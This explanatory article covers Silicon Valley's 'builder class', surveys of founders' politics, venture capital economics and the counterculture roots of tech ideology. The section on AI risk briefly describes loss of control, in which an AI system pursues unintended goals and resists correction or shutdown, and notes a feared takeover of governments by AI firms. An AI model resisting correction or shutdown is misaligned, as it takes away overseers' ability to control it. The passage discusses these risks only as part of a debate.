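# Silicon Valley's "builder class", techno-optimism and the public debate about AI risk

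## Who are the "builder class", and what is the argument about AI?

The "builder class" is a name for technology founders and investors who want to reform society as well as run companies. They believe progress comes mainly from people who make new things, and many see regulators and critics as the main obstacle. Many are also techno-optimists, who think more technology is usually the best cure for the problems technology causes. Because they finance and run much of the AI industry, their outlook has become one side of a public argument about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and whether governments should restrain the companies that develop it.

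The Economist reported the phrase "builder class" on December 20, 2022, in "The new tech worldview", and credited it to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir who now invests in startups. The magazine also named Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier. It traced their thinking to two mentors: Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, and Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist who co-founded the startup school Y Combinator and later chose Altman to run it. Schleifer (2021), in *It’s Good to Be Wealthy*, also calls Thiel Lonsdale's longtime mentor. The Economist found that these men shared a frustration with slow progress, a belief that money and brains could speed it up again, and a habit of winning status through essays. Many of these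 ideas were already present in the 1990s, when Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a "Californian Ideology" of counterculture, free markets and faith in technology.

Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, used the phrase before The Economist did. In April 2022 her essay *The Case for American Seriousness* called on "the builder class" to put up housing, schools and factories while older institutions decayed. Her evidence of decay included two years of closed schools and an empty downtown San Francisco. She describes builders broadly, as "ordinary, extraordinary people", and calls building a political philosophy that is "neither red nor blue".

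In *Jefferson and America's Lost Idea*, Lonsdale describes a more exclusive group, borrowing Thomas Jefferson's term "natural aristocracy" for an elite of virtue and talent rather than birth. Technology founders hold trillions of dollars in shares, he writes, but too many of them neglect their duty to repair institutions and found new ones. He praises the Collison brothers for their dedication to science and offers his own projects as examples, among them a new university in Austin and an institute that works to change state laws. His argument has a gap, because by his own account Jefferson relied on voters to pick out the natural aristocrats. The founders rose through success in markets, which is evidence of talent but not much evidence of virtue.

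The essays matter because ideas have unusual prestige in Silicon Valley. Tanner Greer, a conservative writer with many readers in the industry, observes in *The Silicon Valley Canon*, published on Scholar's Stage, that founders see themselves as men of action who distrust credentials and value knowledge as a tool. When Greer asked him a question, Collison replied with a list of 43 books and websites that he thought covered the most influential ideas in Silicon Valley. The optimists and the people worried about AI share much of the same formative reading. The list includes Graham's essays and Thiel's *Zero to One*, along with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the website LessWrong, two of the main sources of the fear that AI could escape human control.

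### Where the boundary runs

Most technology workers do not belong to the builder class, and many dislike its politics. Riccardi (2025) described a widening gap between the industry's leaders and its staff in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*. Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris in 2024, after several of the best-known investors had publicly supported Donald Trump.

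A salaried engineer at a large company may write code that millions of people use, but she does not choose what the company builds or who buys it, and if she objects, her usual recourse is a petition. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed one in late 2025, warning that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the climate (Paoli, 2025). Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to refuse to let the government use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting (Fortune, 2026). Such protests have become less effective at Google. In 2018, staff pressure led the company to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. Since then, a source told Fortune (2026), Google has shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees used to organize.

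Some builders openly look down on salaried employees. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes how effective accelerationists treat the comfortable Big Tech employee as the prime example of timidity. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement, begun online in 2022, to develop technology as fast as possible. Big Tech engineers can join the builder class, but they generally have to resign first, as e/acc's best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, did. He left after three years, took out a loan and started a company.

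A hired chief executive is also outside the builder class. Sundar Pichai has run Google since 2015 and commands far more money and talent than most founders ever will. But he joined the company as an employee, its two founders still control most of the shareholder votes, and when he speaks about regulation he speaks for the firm. The industry's lobby likewise defends companies' interests, whatever their leaders think about civilization. Builders often see those interests as opposed to their own. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, presented startups, or "Little Tech", as a separate political cause and named bad government policy as the greatest threat to them. Their firm also lobbies, but for young companies in which it owns shares.

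Dario Amodei is harder to place because he has every trait that The Economist listed, but he also thinks that AI could go catastrophically wrong and favors rules to prevent it. He worked on AI safety as a researcher, became head of research at OpenAI, left, and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, a rival with a declared focus on safety. He has raised billions from investors and writes long essays about how AI could speed up science and medicine. It makes sense to count him as a member of the builder class, which means that membership depends on position and ambition and does not determine a person's view of AI risk.

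It also does not determine how a person votes. The "tech right" is a narrower, political label, which RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) credits to a 2023 post by the writer Richard Hanania about the rightward turn of Elon Musk, the investor David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. Lonsdale fits the label, but Altman, who called himself "politically homeless" in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), does not fit it well. RealClearBooks reports that Silicon Valley has sent 70 to 80 percent of its political donations to Democrats since 2000. In 2024, before the election and before technology executives attended Trump's inauguration, The New York Review of Books judged Trumpism "a minority tendency" among the industry's elite. By March 2026, Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) described a well-funded right-wing intelligentsia in San Francisco, which is compatible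 with the earlier judgment because a wealthy minority could support many writers.

Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley culture on jasmi.news, describes the tech right as part of a larger "progress coalition" that also includes liberals who want more housing, clean energy and research funding. Its members share an impatience with rules that slow construction and invention, and in the argument about AI that impatience matters more than party. A 2017 survey recounted in American Affairs similarly found that technology founders favored higher taxes on the rich but opposed much regulation.

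It is doubtful whether the builders are really a class, and for now the word describes an aspiration as much as a fact. Greer argues that a governing class needs a political coalition, a common economic base, and institutions and customs that set it apart. Kabaservice (2026), in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, compares today's technology elite with earlier American elites and finds plenty of wealth but little of the public responsibility or institutional "glue" that held the earlier elites together. Greer also complains that the builders will not commit to a party. Their institutions are only now appearing. They include Lonsdale's university and a school, the Horowitz Andreessen Academy, which *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy* (Torenberg, 2026) announced in September 2026.

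### How venture capital pays

Most of the builders made their money through venture capital, and its economics help explain how they think about risk. A venture firm raises a fund from pension schemes, universities and wealthy families. It buys stakes in young companies and waits, often for ten years, until some of them are sold or listed on a stock exchange. The partners typically take a yearly fee of about 2% and a fifth of the profits.

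Most companies that venture capitalists back disappoint. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups. Twelve go bankrupt, seven return exactly what the fund put in, and one grows fiftyfold. The fund has turned $100 million into $285 million, with $250 million coming from one company. The other nineteen took $95 million and returned $35 million. Investors call this pattern a power law. Good venture capitalists learn to fear missing a great company more than backing one that fails, because a bad investment can lose only the stake, while missing the one great success ruins the fund.

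Few firms find enough of these successes. *Top venture investors on how AI changes the logic of investing* (Dong Jing, 2026), a Chinese-language report, quotes a guest on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast as saying that only 20 of about 3,000 American venture firms have sustained a threefold return, after fees, over the past two decades. The guest is a longtime investor in venture funds and the figure makes his hosts look good, but lopsided returns are well known in the business. AI has increased the sums involved. A partner at the venture firm Benchmark said in June 2026 that some funds had put $3 billion to $4 billion into one AI company and might make five times their money in under five years, as Dong Jing reported in *A Benchmark partner on valuing companies in the AI era*. Such an investment would return $15 billion to $20 billion.

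### AI risk and the proposals to contain it

The largest of these investments go to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. There are few of these labs because the work is so expensive. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz put the cost of training one frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion (Dong Jing, 2026, *Top talent flocks to AI infrastructure*).

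AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The harm could come from misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from an accident, such as a system that runs something vital failing in a way its makers did not foresee. People disagree most about loss of control, in which a highly capable system pursues goals that nobody intended and resists attempts to correct it or switch it off. Kabaservice mentions a more political danger, that AI companies might gather enough economic and even military power to take over governments.

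Two groups, the rationalists and the effective altruists, worked on these questions long before the public took notice. The rationalists are an online community devoted to reasoning clearly and correcting mental biases. The community formed in the 2000s around the blog Overcoming Bias and its successor, LessWrong. One of its founding figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with a given sum of money. A standard example is buying mosquito nets to prevent malaria, which even Liberal Currents' hostile *Elon Musk's Artificial God* acknowledges. Some effective altruists concluded that preventing a catastrophe could save more lives than any other cause, and became early funders of AI safety research.

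In 2023 the worry spread to people running AI companies. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and Musk signed it. In May Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety about the "risk of extinction from AI". Asparouhova points out that this was odd, since people who develop a technology normally advocate for it. She also records the suspicion that the big labs were courting government to gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

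Proposed measures vary widely in severity. Testing rules require a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to let outsiders do so. Disclosure rules require it to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. Liability rules let it go ahead but make it pay for the harm its product causes. Licensing requires it to satisfy a regulator before it trains or releases a powerful model. A pause stops all work above some level of capability, for everyone, until a deadline passes or some condition is met. All of these count as cautious AI governance, but a person can consistently support testing and disclosure and still think a pause would be a disaster, as many builders do.

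The builders' case against caution starts with the harm done by delay. If AI can discover medicines and make energy and education cheap, each year of delay leaves people sick or poor whom it would have helped. Andreessen took this argument furthest in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023), an unfriendly account, summarizes the manifesto as accusing those who oppose unrestricted AI development of having blood on their hands. Builders add that engineers learn what is dangerous by putting things to use, that nobody can write good rules for hazards nobody has seen, and that heavy regulation would protect the largest companies and help China catch up. People who favor caution mostly accept that the benefits are real, and some of them run frontier labs. They reply that trial and error works only when the errors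 are survivable. When a startup fails, its backers lose their money, but the failure of a very powerful AI system could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and there might be no second attempt. They also doubt that companies racing for an enormous prize will slow down voluntarily. The two sides disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether there would be any warning. They disagree just as much about whether the company that wants to go ahead or the government that wants to stop it should have to prove its case first.

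## Do tech founders and investors think differently from other people?

The essays come from a few dozen prominent people, who may not represent the thousands of others who found and run technology companies. Researchers have studied the larger group mainly through surveys, and they find that most founders support taxing the rich but dislike regulation, especially rules on hiring and firing. The best survey dates from 2017 and has no questions about AI risk. It describes the attitudes founders brought to the AI debate, which may differ from their opinions about AI.

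### An early poll of founders

Gregory Ferenstein, a journalist who had directed political writing at the technology site TechCrunch, made one of the first attempts to answer this question. He emailed thousands of founders chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of startups, and got a sample of 147. He also interviewed several of the industry's best-known figures. In City Journal he called the founders "pro-capitalist collectivists". They disliked unions and thought that government should run more like a business, but 59% favored a health-care mandate, compared with 21% of self-described libertarians. 62% said that personal decisions affect enough other people to justify government intervention.

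They expected a very unequal future. Paul Graham had written, "I've become an expert on how to increase economic inequality", and few prominent figures objected, and those who did mostly disliked his tone. Ferenstein most often heard the forecast that a small number of very talented people would create more and more of the wealth, while everyone else lived on part-time gig work and government aid. Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, favored a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, funded largely by taxes on the most successful. He imagined it would free future novelists who were driving for Uber.

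Ferenstein added his poll questions about inequality late, and only 12 to 14 founders answered them. All of them said that an economy that paid people exactly what they contributed would be unequal. Most other people would probably agree, since few believe that everyone contributes the same amount. About eight of twelve founders thought that the richest tenth would receive at least half of all income in such an economy. With so few answers, the true share of founders who think so could be anywhere from about 39% to 86%.

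### The 2017 survey

Ferenstein then joined the political scientists Broockman and Malhotra for a much larger study, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They emailed 4,245 people whom Crunchbase listed as founders or chief executives, and 691 (16%) replied in the last week of February 2017. After removing people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, they had 603. They put the same questions to 1,152 donors to the two main parties, about 7% of those they contacted, and to 1,636 members of the public. They had registered their predictions in advance, which made it harder to fit a theory to the results afterward.

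The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded and still ran a company of up to about 100 people. Founders whose companies had shut down were harder to reach, so the sample underrepresents them. It also covers founders and executives rather than venture capitalists, and few respondents can have been as rich or famous as the men The Economist profiled.

On most subjects they were firmly liberal. In 2016, three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton and 9% Donald Trump. On redistribution, 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. On social issues, 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% supported gun control, and 79% thought abortion was a personal choice. They were also unusually internationalist, as 87% thought free trade agreements were a good thing, 56% wanted more immigration, and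 44% said that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans.

Broockman and colleagues found that tech founders were more conservative than ordinary Republicans on a combined scale of attitudes to regulation, and close to Republican donors. Among founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier, while most Democratic donors wanted to make it harder. Some 74% of founders thought unions had too much influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors, and 70% of founders opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

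The researchers also asked everyone to choose among four statements about whether the government should "tightly regulate business" and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programs. Founders were the only group in this comparison in which a majority chose high taxes and light regulation.

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
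| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Wealth does not explain the pattern, because the millionaires in the public sample split almost evenly among three of the options, though there were only about 70 of them. Running a company does not seem to explain it either. Most American chief executives are still conservative, according to research described in ProMarket, although liberal ones have become more common.

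The survey gives little support for the common description of Silicon Valley as libertarian. Only 23.5% of founders agreed that they would like a society in which government did nothing except provide defense and police, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats. Some writers prefer the term "liberaltarian", which Gelfand (2020) discussed with two of the researchers in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*. Malhotra summarized the founders' view for him as "Let the markets operate how they should and redistribute income after the fact."

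Founders were also less hostile to regulation than their place on the combined scale suggests. The researchers separately asked whether regulation of six industries should increase (scored 0), stay the same (0.5) or decrease (1). Founders averaged about 0.28 for finance, health insurance and oil and gas, and about 0.35 for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. On balance, they wanted somewhat more regulation of these industries, including the technological ones, though less than Democrats did. Someone who resents rules in general may still accept a rule for a particular danger, so this survey does not show that most founders oppose every safety rule for AI.

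### Values or self-interest?

Broockman and colleagues used an experiment about prices to test whether founders who oppose regulation are simply protecting their companies. They asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% said Uber's practice was fair and 96% said the florists' practice was. Among the public, 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's practice was fair, and majorities of both parties thought the florists' practice was unfair.

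Founders' support for market pricing didn't fall when the question was about flowers. It should have fallen if they were only defending the technology industry, so the result is good evidence that they believe in market pricing as a principle. It doesn't rule out broader self-interest, since founders set prices as part of their work and may sympathize with anyone else who does.

A second experiment varied the standard statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good." Some people saw "the technology industry" in place of "business", and others saw banks or drug companies. On a four-point scale, founders' agreement rose by 0.28 points for technology and fell by 0.50 for banks. Democratic donors' agreement rose by 0.46 for technology and fell by 0.32 for banks, so the gap between the two industries was 0.78 points in both groups. Many donors with no stake in technology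 evidently thought, in early 2017, that it needed less regulation than banking, so the founders' gap alone is not clear evidence of favoritism toward their own industry. But it was twice the 0.39-point gap among ordinary Democrats, so founders did treat their own industry more favorably than typical members of the party did.

The researchers also looked for people who shared the founders' interests but did not yet have companies. In March 2018 they surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among computer science majors, 57% chose the combination of high taxes and light regulation, about the same share as among founders. The share among biology majors was 39%. The computer science students also had similar views to the founders on whether it was fair for Uber and florists to raise prices.

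Students think about their future earnings, and some computer science majors probably expected to start companies. But people who expected to be rich and cared only about their own money would not support higher taxes on the wealthy. Unlike the founders, the students viewed labor unions much as other Democrats did. The belief in markets seems to form early, while the dislike of unions may come from employing people. Neither finding shows how much each motive contributes, and Broockman told Gelfand he was sure self-interest played some part.

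### The 100 richest people in tech

The survey covers many moderately successful founders and few, if any, billionaires. *A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) instead studied the very top of the industry, starting with the Forbes list of the 100 richest people in technology in 2017. Ninety-four of them were men, half were American and 17 were Chinese, and together they owned $1.08 trillion. The researchers approached everyone on the list but obtained only one face-to-face interview, so they turned to what the group had published, including letters about philanthropy and 49,790 tweets from the 30 members who had verified accounts in English. For comparison, they collected the same number of tweets from a random sample of American users.

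Their title comes from Karl Marx. In the usual reading, people who share an economic position, such as factory workers who live on wages, form a class "in itself". They become a class "for itself" when they recognize their common interests and organize to pursue them. Brockmann and colleagues use "class for itself" more loosely, to mean a group with a distinctive view of the world. This definition is easier to satisfy than Tanner Greer's requirement that a governing class have its own coalition and institutions.

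They looked for that view by checking whether each tweet contained any word from a list, a method known as "bag of words" that ignores grammar and word order. To measure belief in merit, they used words and synonyms from the Merriam-Webster thesaurus, including "deserve", "earn" and "excellen*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. At least one of these words appeared in 4,633 of the rich group's tweets (9.3%) and 2,267 of the ordinary users' tweets (4.6%). The researchers concluded that the tech elite is more meritocratic, meaning that it believes more strongly that rewards should follow talent and effort.

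But the list also contains "great*", one of the two words that the rich group used most. A billionaire who writes "Great to see the team in Austin today" adds one to the count for merit without expressing any opinion about who deserves what. "Plus", "value", "account" and "rate" are also on the list. The groups differ by 2,366 tweets, or about 79 for each of the 30 accounts. The accounts averaged about 1,660 tweets each, so an extra "great" in one of every 21 tweets would produce the whole difference. People who promote companies in public probably do use the word that often. Brockmann and colleagues do not report the result without "great*". They did repeat the test with a longer, established list of words about achievement and again found about twice as many among the rich. But people who run companies naturally write about achievement, which is different from believing that society rewards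 the deserving.

The 49,790 tweets came from only 30 people. Tweets by one person resemble one another, so each additional tweet adds less information than a tweet by someone new. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of tweets, m is the number per author and ρ measures how alike one author's tweets are. If ρ were only 0.05, the 49,790 tweets would be equivalent to about 590 independent ones. A difference as large as 9.3% against 4.6% would probably hold up after this correction, but the smaller differences in the study are much less certain. No correction can make up for the absence of the 70 people on the list who did not tweet in English from a verified account.

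The evidence that builders have a distinctive sense of mission is weaker still. Brockmann and colleagues compared letters by 17 technology billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, with letters by other signatories. The technology group wrote less about religion and used more positive language for the length of their letters. But the other signatories promised a better world just as often. The wish to improve the world appears to be common among billionaires who give to charity, although builders often present it as something that sets them apart.

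Brockmann and colleagues argue that the group's views on democracy are contradictory. The rich used words about democracy in 2.7% of their tweets, compared with 1.4% for ordinary users, but this word list is also flawed. It includes "popular" and "conferenc*", so an invitation to a software conference would count. The argument for a contradiction rests on which words appeared in the same tweets. Words about power tended to appear with words about money (a correlation of 0.21) and with words about democracy (0.11), while words about money and democracy had almost no connection (0.01). The researchers call this logically inconsistent and infer that the elite denies a link between money and democracy.

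The inference fails because money and democracy can each correlate weakly with power without correlating with each other. The corresponding figure for ordinary users, 0.05, was also close to zero. A stronger argument in the same article, which does not depend on tweets, is that great wealth lets its owners influence elections and public life through donations and philanthropy, whatever they believe about political equality.

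Finally, the researchers trained software to classify tweets as coming from the rich group or from the public. The best version was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They treat this as evidence of a "class for itself". But the group's most common words included "tesla", "uber" and "salesforce", and software could identify oil executives or football coaches by similar clues. When the researchers used only the themes in their theory, such as merit, democracy and the future, those themes explained about 5% of the variation. The very rich in technology write differently from the public, but the evidence that they share a political philosophy is still thin.

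### Did founders move right in 2024?

Both datasets predate 2020. Since then Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and several others have backed Trump, for reasons that included taxes, antitrust, cryptocurrency and AI rules. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 survey, so the evidence on whether other founders followed them comes from votes, donations and partial polls.

Riccardi reported that Santa Clara County, the tech industry's home, swung 8 points toward Trump in 2024, the same as California as a whole. Founders are too few to affect a county's result, though, so the figure mostly reflects the votes of their employees and neighbors.

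Donations give a more dramatic picture, but it depends on the period covered. In a June 2024 report on Silicon Valley's politics, the Los Angeles Times (2024) cited an analysis by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks campaign money. It found that 71.7% of $25.8 million in contributions had gone to Democrats and 22.1% to Republicans, but the largest donations had not yet been made. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) covers the whole election but combines billionaires from technology and finance. They gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, and about $509 million more to Republicans in 2024.

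Musk gave $294 million. If the Post's total includes his money, the other billionaires still gave about $215 million more to Republicans than to Democrats, so he was not the only cause of the reversal. But the figures do not separate technology from finance, which has large Republican donors. They also don't show how many donors favored each party. If 99 founders each gave $100,000 to Democrats and one gave $20 million to Republicans, Republicans would receive two thirds of the money.

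A campaign finance researcher told Straight Arrow News, for its article *Silicon Valley leans historically left*, that Trump's early technology backers in 2024 were mostly new to political giving, and that the chief executives of the biggest companies began giving once he was clearly returning to power. Those executives may have given more to gain access than out of belief. The New York Review of Books found that most of Trump's prominent supporters in the Valley had once opposed him. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in 2016 that he would "absolutely" remove a board member for donating to Trump, but in June 2024 he sat beside Trump at a fundraiser.

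In *Understanding the new Tech Right* (Noahpinion, July 2024), the economics writer Noah Smith judged that stories of an industry-wide turn to the right "exaggerate enormously" and that the list of famous converts was short. More than 800 venture capitalists signed a pledge to support Kamala Harris. The organizers, VCs for Kamala (2024), surveyed the signatories that August, and Quartz reported that 89% strongly agreed that a "handful of billionaires" could not represent the industry's views. The survey covered only people who had endorsed Harris, so it cannot show how many other investors supported her opponent, but it does show that a sizable group rejected the best-known men as their spokesmen.

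The number of quiet Trump supporters is harder to estimate. Eoghan McCabe, chief executive of the software company Intercom, attended the June fundraiser and told The Spectator that he knew other founders who felt as he did, but not how many. He said supporting Trump was "still taboo". If he was right, public endorsements in 2024 understated the shift, and any later increase may partly reflect people disclosing opinions they already held.

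Most of the money has continued to go to Republicans. Lake (2026) reported in *Money usually wins elections* that the 50 billionaire families who spent the most on the 2026 midterms had directed about 79% of that spending to Republican causes by March 1. The figure comes from Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive group, and covers every industry, not just tech. Musk, who had said in 2025 that he would give less, had donated at least $90 million by the end of June. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, remained one of the Democrats' most reliable large donors.

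These records fit a large shift of money by a few very rich people better than a broad political shift among founders. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), Malhotra looked back on the survey and suspected that technology elites were moving right on pandemic restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence of this. Some founders may have changed parties without changing their opinions. Those who wanted high taxes on the rich and light regulation in 2017 could not get both from either party, and light regulation may have come to matter more to them when the Biden administration began to regulate their industry more actively.

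## Where did the outlook come from?

The builders' outlook took about fifty years to form. The communes of the 1960s contributed the hope that tools could change society without politics, and the internet boom of the 1990s added faith in free markets. Around 2011 Peter Thiel and others began to complain that progress had slowed, and by 2020 prominent investors were calling on the whole country to build. Many of the people who fear advanced AI share this history.

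### Communes and computers

Fred Turner, a former journalist who teaches at Stanford, wrote the standard history of the early years, *From counterculture to cyberculture* (2006). He distinguishes two groups usually lumped together as hippies. The New Left organized political parties and marched against the Vietnam War. The "New Communalists" gave up on politics and hoped to change society by changing consciousness. Between 1967 and 1970 tens of thousands of young people set out to found communes, many of them in the mountains and woods. They hated the military's giant weapons systems but liked small tools, from axes and hoes to slide projectors and LSD, which they thought would make people self-sufficient and bring them together. In 1968 Stewart Brand started the Whole Earth Catalog to guide them to such tools.

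Hippies also borrowed from the military research they opposed. The laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War had developed a loose, entrepreneurial way of working, along with cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines regulate themselves through feedback. Hippies read Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, and began to picture the world as a single web of information.

By 1973 nearly all the communes had dissolved. In *Don't Be Evil* (2017), an interview with Logic magazine, Turner attributed this to their abolishing formal rules, which left them no way to negotiate openly who got what. Charismatic men took charge instead, and many communes became authoritarian and racially segregated. Their former members stayed around San Francisco, needed work, and often found it in the growing computer industry.

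Brand already knew the computer industry. In December 1968 he ran a video camera while Douglas Engelbart's team from the Stanford Research Institute showed 3,000 engineers a computer with a mouse, keyboard and screen. In the early 1980s he began to argue that computer engineers were the true heirs of the communes, and he called computers "the new LSD". In 1995 he claimed in Time that the personal computer and the internet had grown directly out of the counterculture.

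Turner accepts only part of this. The Defense Department had paid for much of Engelbart's work since 1963, and most of the technical features of personal computing existed by 1972. Hobbyists with countercultural sympathies did found Apple and other companies. But the counterculture mainly contributed the belief that a desktop computer would free its owner from bureaucracy, an idea that didn't follow from the technology itself.

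Brand's circle spread that belief through the WELL, an online community that opened in 1985, and through Wired magazine, which its members helped create in 1993. The belief was also useful to companies. Turner told Logic that if Silicon Valley can persuade Washington that it is the home of the future, it can seek deregulation by asking, "Why regulate the future?" He still thought much of the idealism was sincere. At Google, he watched people reason that because information is good for everyone and Google provides it, whatever is good for Google must be good for everyone.

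### The Californian Ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster, named this mixture in an essay published in the London magazine Mute on September 1, 1995. A longer version followed in 1996. They wanted to know how hippies and conservative businessmen, who had been on opposite sides of a street battle in Berkeley in 1969, had come to share the same beliefs.

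In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron argued that the left and the right both expected computer networks to produce the society they already wanted. The left imagined an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak freely and share what they made, while the right imagined an "electronic marketplace" where anyone could become an entrepreneur. Nobody had to choose between them because technology was supposed to deliver both. A shared dislike of government held the alliance together, although the left resented the state for funding the military and the right for interfering with markets.

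The creed appealed most to a "virtual class" of programmers, engineers and designers. They were well paid and worked with little supervision, but often had short contracts and no security. They enjoyed the cultural freedoms that the hippies had won and depended on the market for their next job. If technology would solve social problems by itself, they would not have to pay higher taxes to solve them.

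Barbrook and Cameron replied with examples from the industry's history. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. For the internet's first twenty years, its development depended almost entirely on federal money, which came through the military and universities. Public money also built California's irrigation systems, highways and universities. Unpaid hobbyists invented the personal computer and many of the internet's key programs. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the American microchip market, California's libertarian computer capitalists joined a state-sponsored cartel to fight them off. The French state had gone much further. Its telephone company launched an online network called Minitel in 1981 and gave away the terminals, and millions of people were soon using it to book tickets and chat.

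The New York Review of Books gives a similar account of the chip industry, which grew up around Stanford to meet the Pentagon's demand for computing. This history disproves the idea that entrepreneurs built Silicon Valley alone. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because a government can fund research and buy the products without deciding what companies may sell. The federal government heavily funded the internet in the 1970s and 1980s, then regulated internet businesses lightly in the 1990s. A founder could accept this history and still oppose licenses for AI models, but could not easily maintain that the state has nothing to contribute.

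### What the critics said

Barbrook and Cameron's essay annoyed many of the people it described. *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) collects the early replies. Louis Rossetto, the editor of Wired, called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". He also answered its warning that the poor would be shut out of the new networks, arguing that rich early customers have to pay high prices before a technology can become cheap enough for everyone else. Mobile phones later spread in much this way, but Minitel had reached the public through free terminals, so high early prices are not always necessary.

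Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that most of its members had not been technological utopians. Turner's later distinction largely settles this, since Kaplan was right about the New Left and Barbrook and Cameron were right about Brand's circle. Franco Berardi, an Italian writer, thought that Europe's technological lag made state intervention a poor model. He had a point about Minitel, which never grew into an international network and closed in 2012. The game designer Celia Pearce accepted the basic diagnosis but said that it left out the personal risks people took and how freely they taught one another.

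Barbrook later admitted in an interview with Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that the two of them had been too busy setting up a master's degree to do any research in California, so they relied on books, magazines and online sources. He remembered Rossetto being most annoyed by their mockery of "Jeffersonian democracy", an ideal that both wings of the movement shared, because they had pointed out that Jefferson owned nearly 200 slaves. Joe Lonsdale's "natural aristocracy" suggests that Jefferson still appeals to builders.

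Turner's archival work has since confirmed the link between the counterculture and the computer business in far more detail. He agrees, in *Cyberspace as the New Frontier*, that the virtual class promoted its vision partly for its own social and economic advantage. Barbrook and Cameron's essay is less reliable as a guide to what most founders believed, since it mainly described the opinions printed in *Wired*. Most founders may not have been very libertarian even then, and the 2017 survey found that most were not.

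### Thiel's complaint and Graham's advice

Unlike Wired's writers, who took rapid progress for granted, Thiel argued in his 2011 essay "The End of the Future" that technology outside computing had advanced very little since about 1970. Airliners flew no faster and energy had not become cheap. His venture firm made the same complaint: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to the length limit on Twitter messages.

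There is good evidence for a slowdown. The economist Robert Gordon estimated that American growth from better technology and organization was only about a third as fast after 1970 as in the previous fifty years. Thiel blames much of the slowdown on regulation, which he thinks burdened the physical world and left software alone. Gordon instead argues that inventions such as electric light, running water and the car could transform daily life only once. If Gordon is right, abolishing rules would speed up growth much less than Thiel hopes.

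Thiel also made the outlook more aggressively political. In *Zero to One* he tells founders to aim for monopoly and recalls that PayPal's early leaders wanted to create a private world currency to replace the dollar. The political scientist Henry Farrell notes in Bloomberg Weekend's *Silicon Valley's Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions* that Thiel wrote the preface to a 2020 edition of *The Sovereign Individual*. The book looks forward to a time when talented people would use the internet to escape from democracies.

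In his 2004 essay "How to Make Wealth", Paul Graham describes a startup as a way to compress a whole working life into a few years. He argues that the amount of wealth in the world is not fixed, so a founder who gets rich by making something people want takes nothing from anyone else. The essay is both career advice and a moral defense of founders, and Y Combinator gave thousands of young programmers a practical way to follow the advice. In 2008 Graham wrote that the message of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was to be smarter, while Silicon Valley's was "You should be more powerful."

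Graham respected established institutions more than Thiel did. He listed great universities and the openness of American culture among the reasons startups do well in the United States. In 2011 Thiel began paying students $100,000 each to leave college.

### The backlash and the call to build

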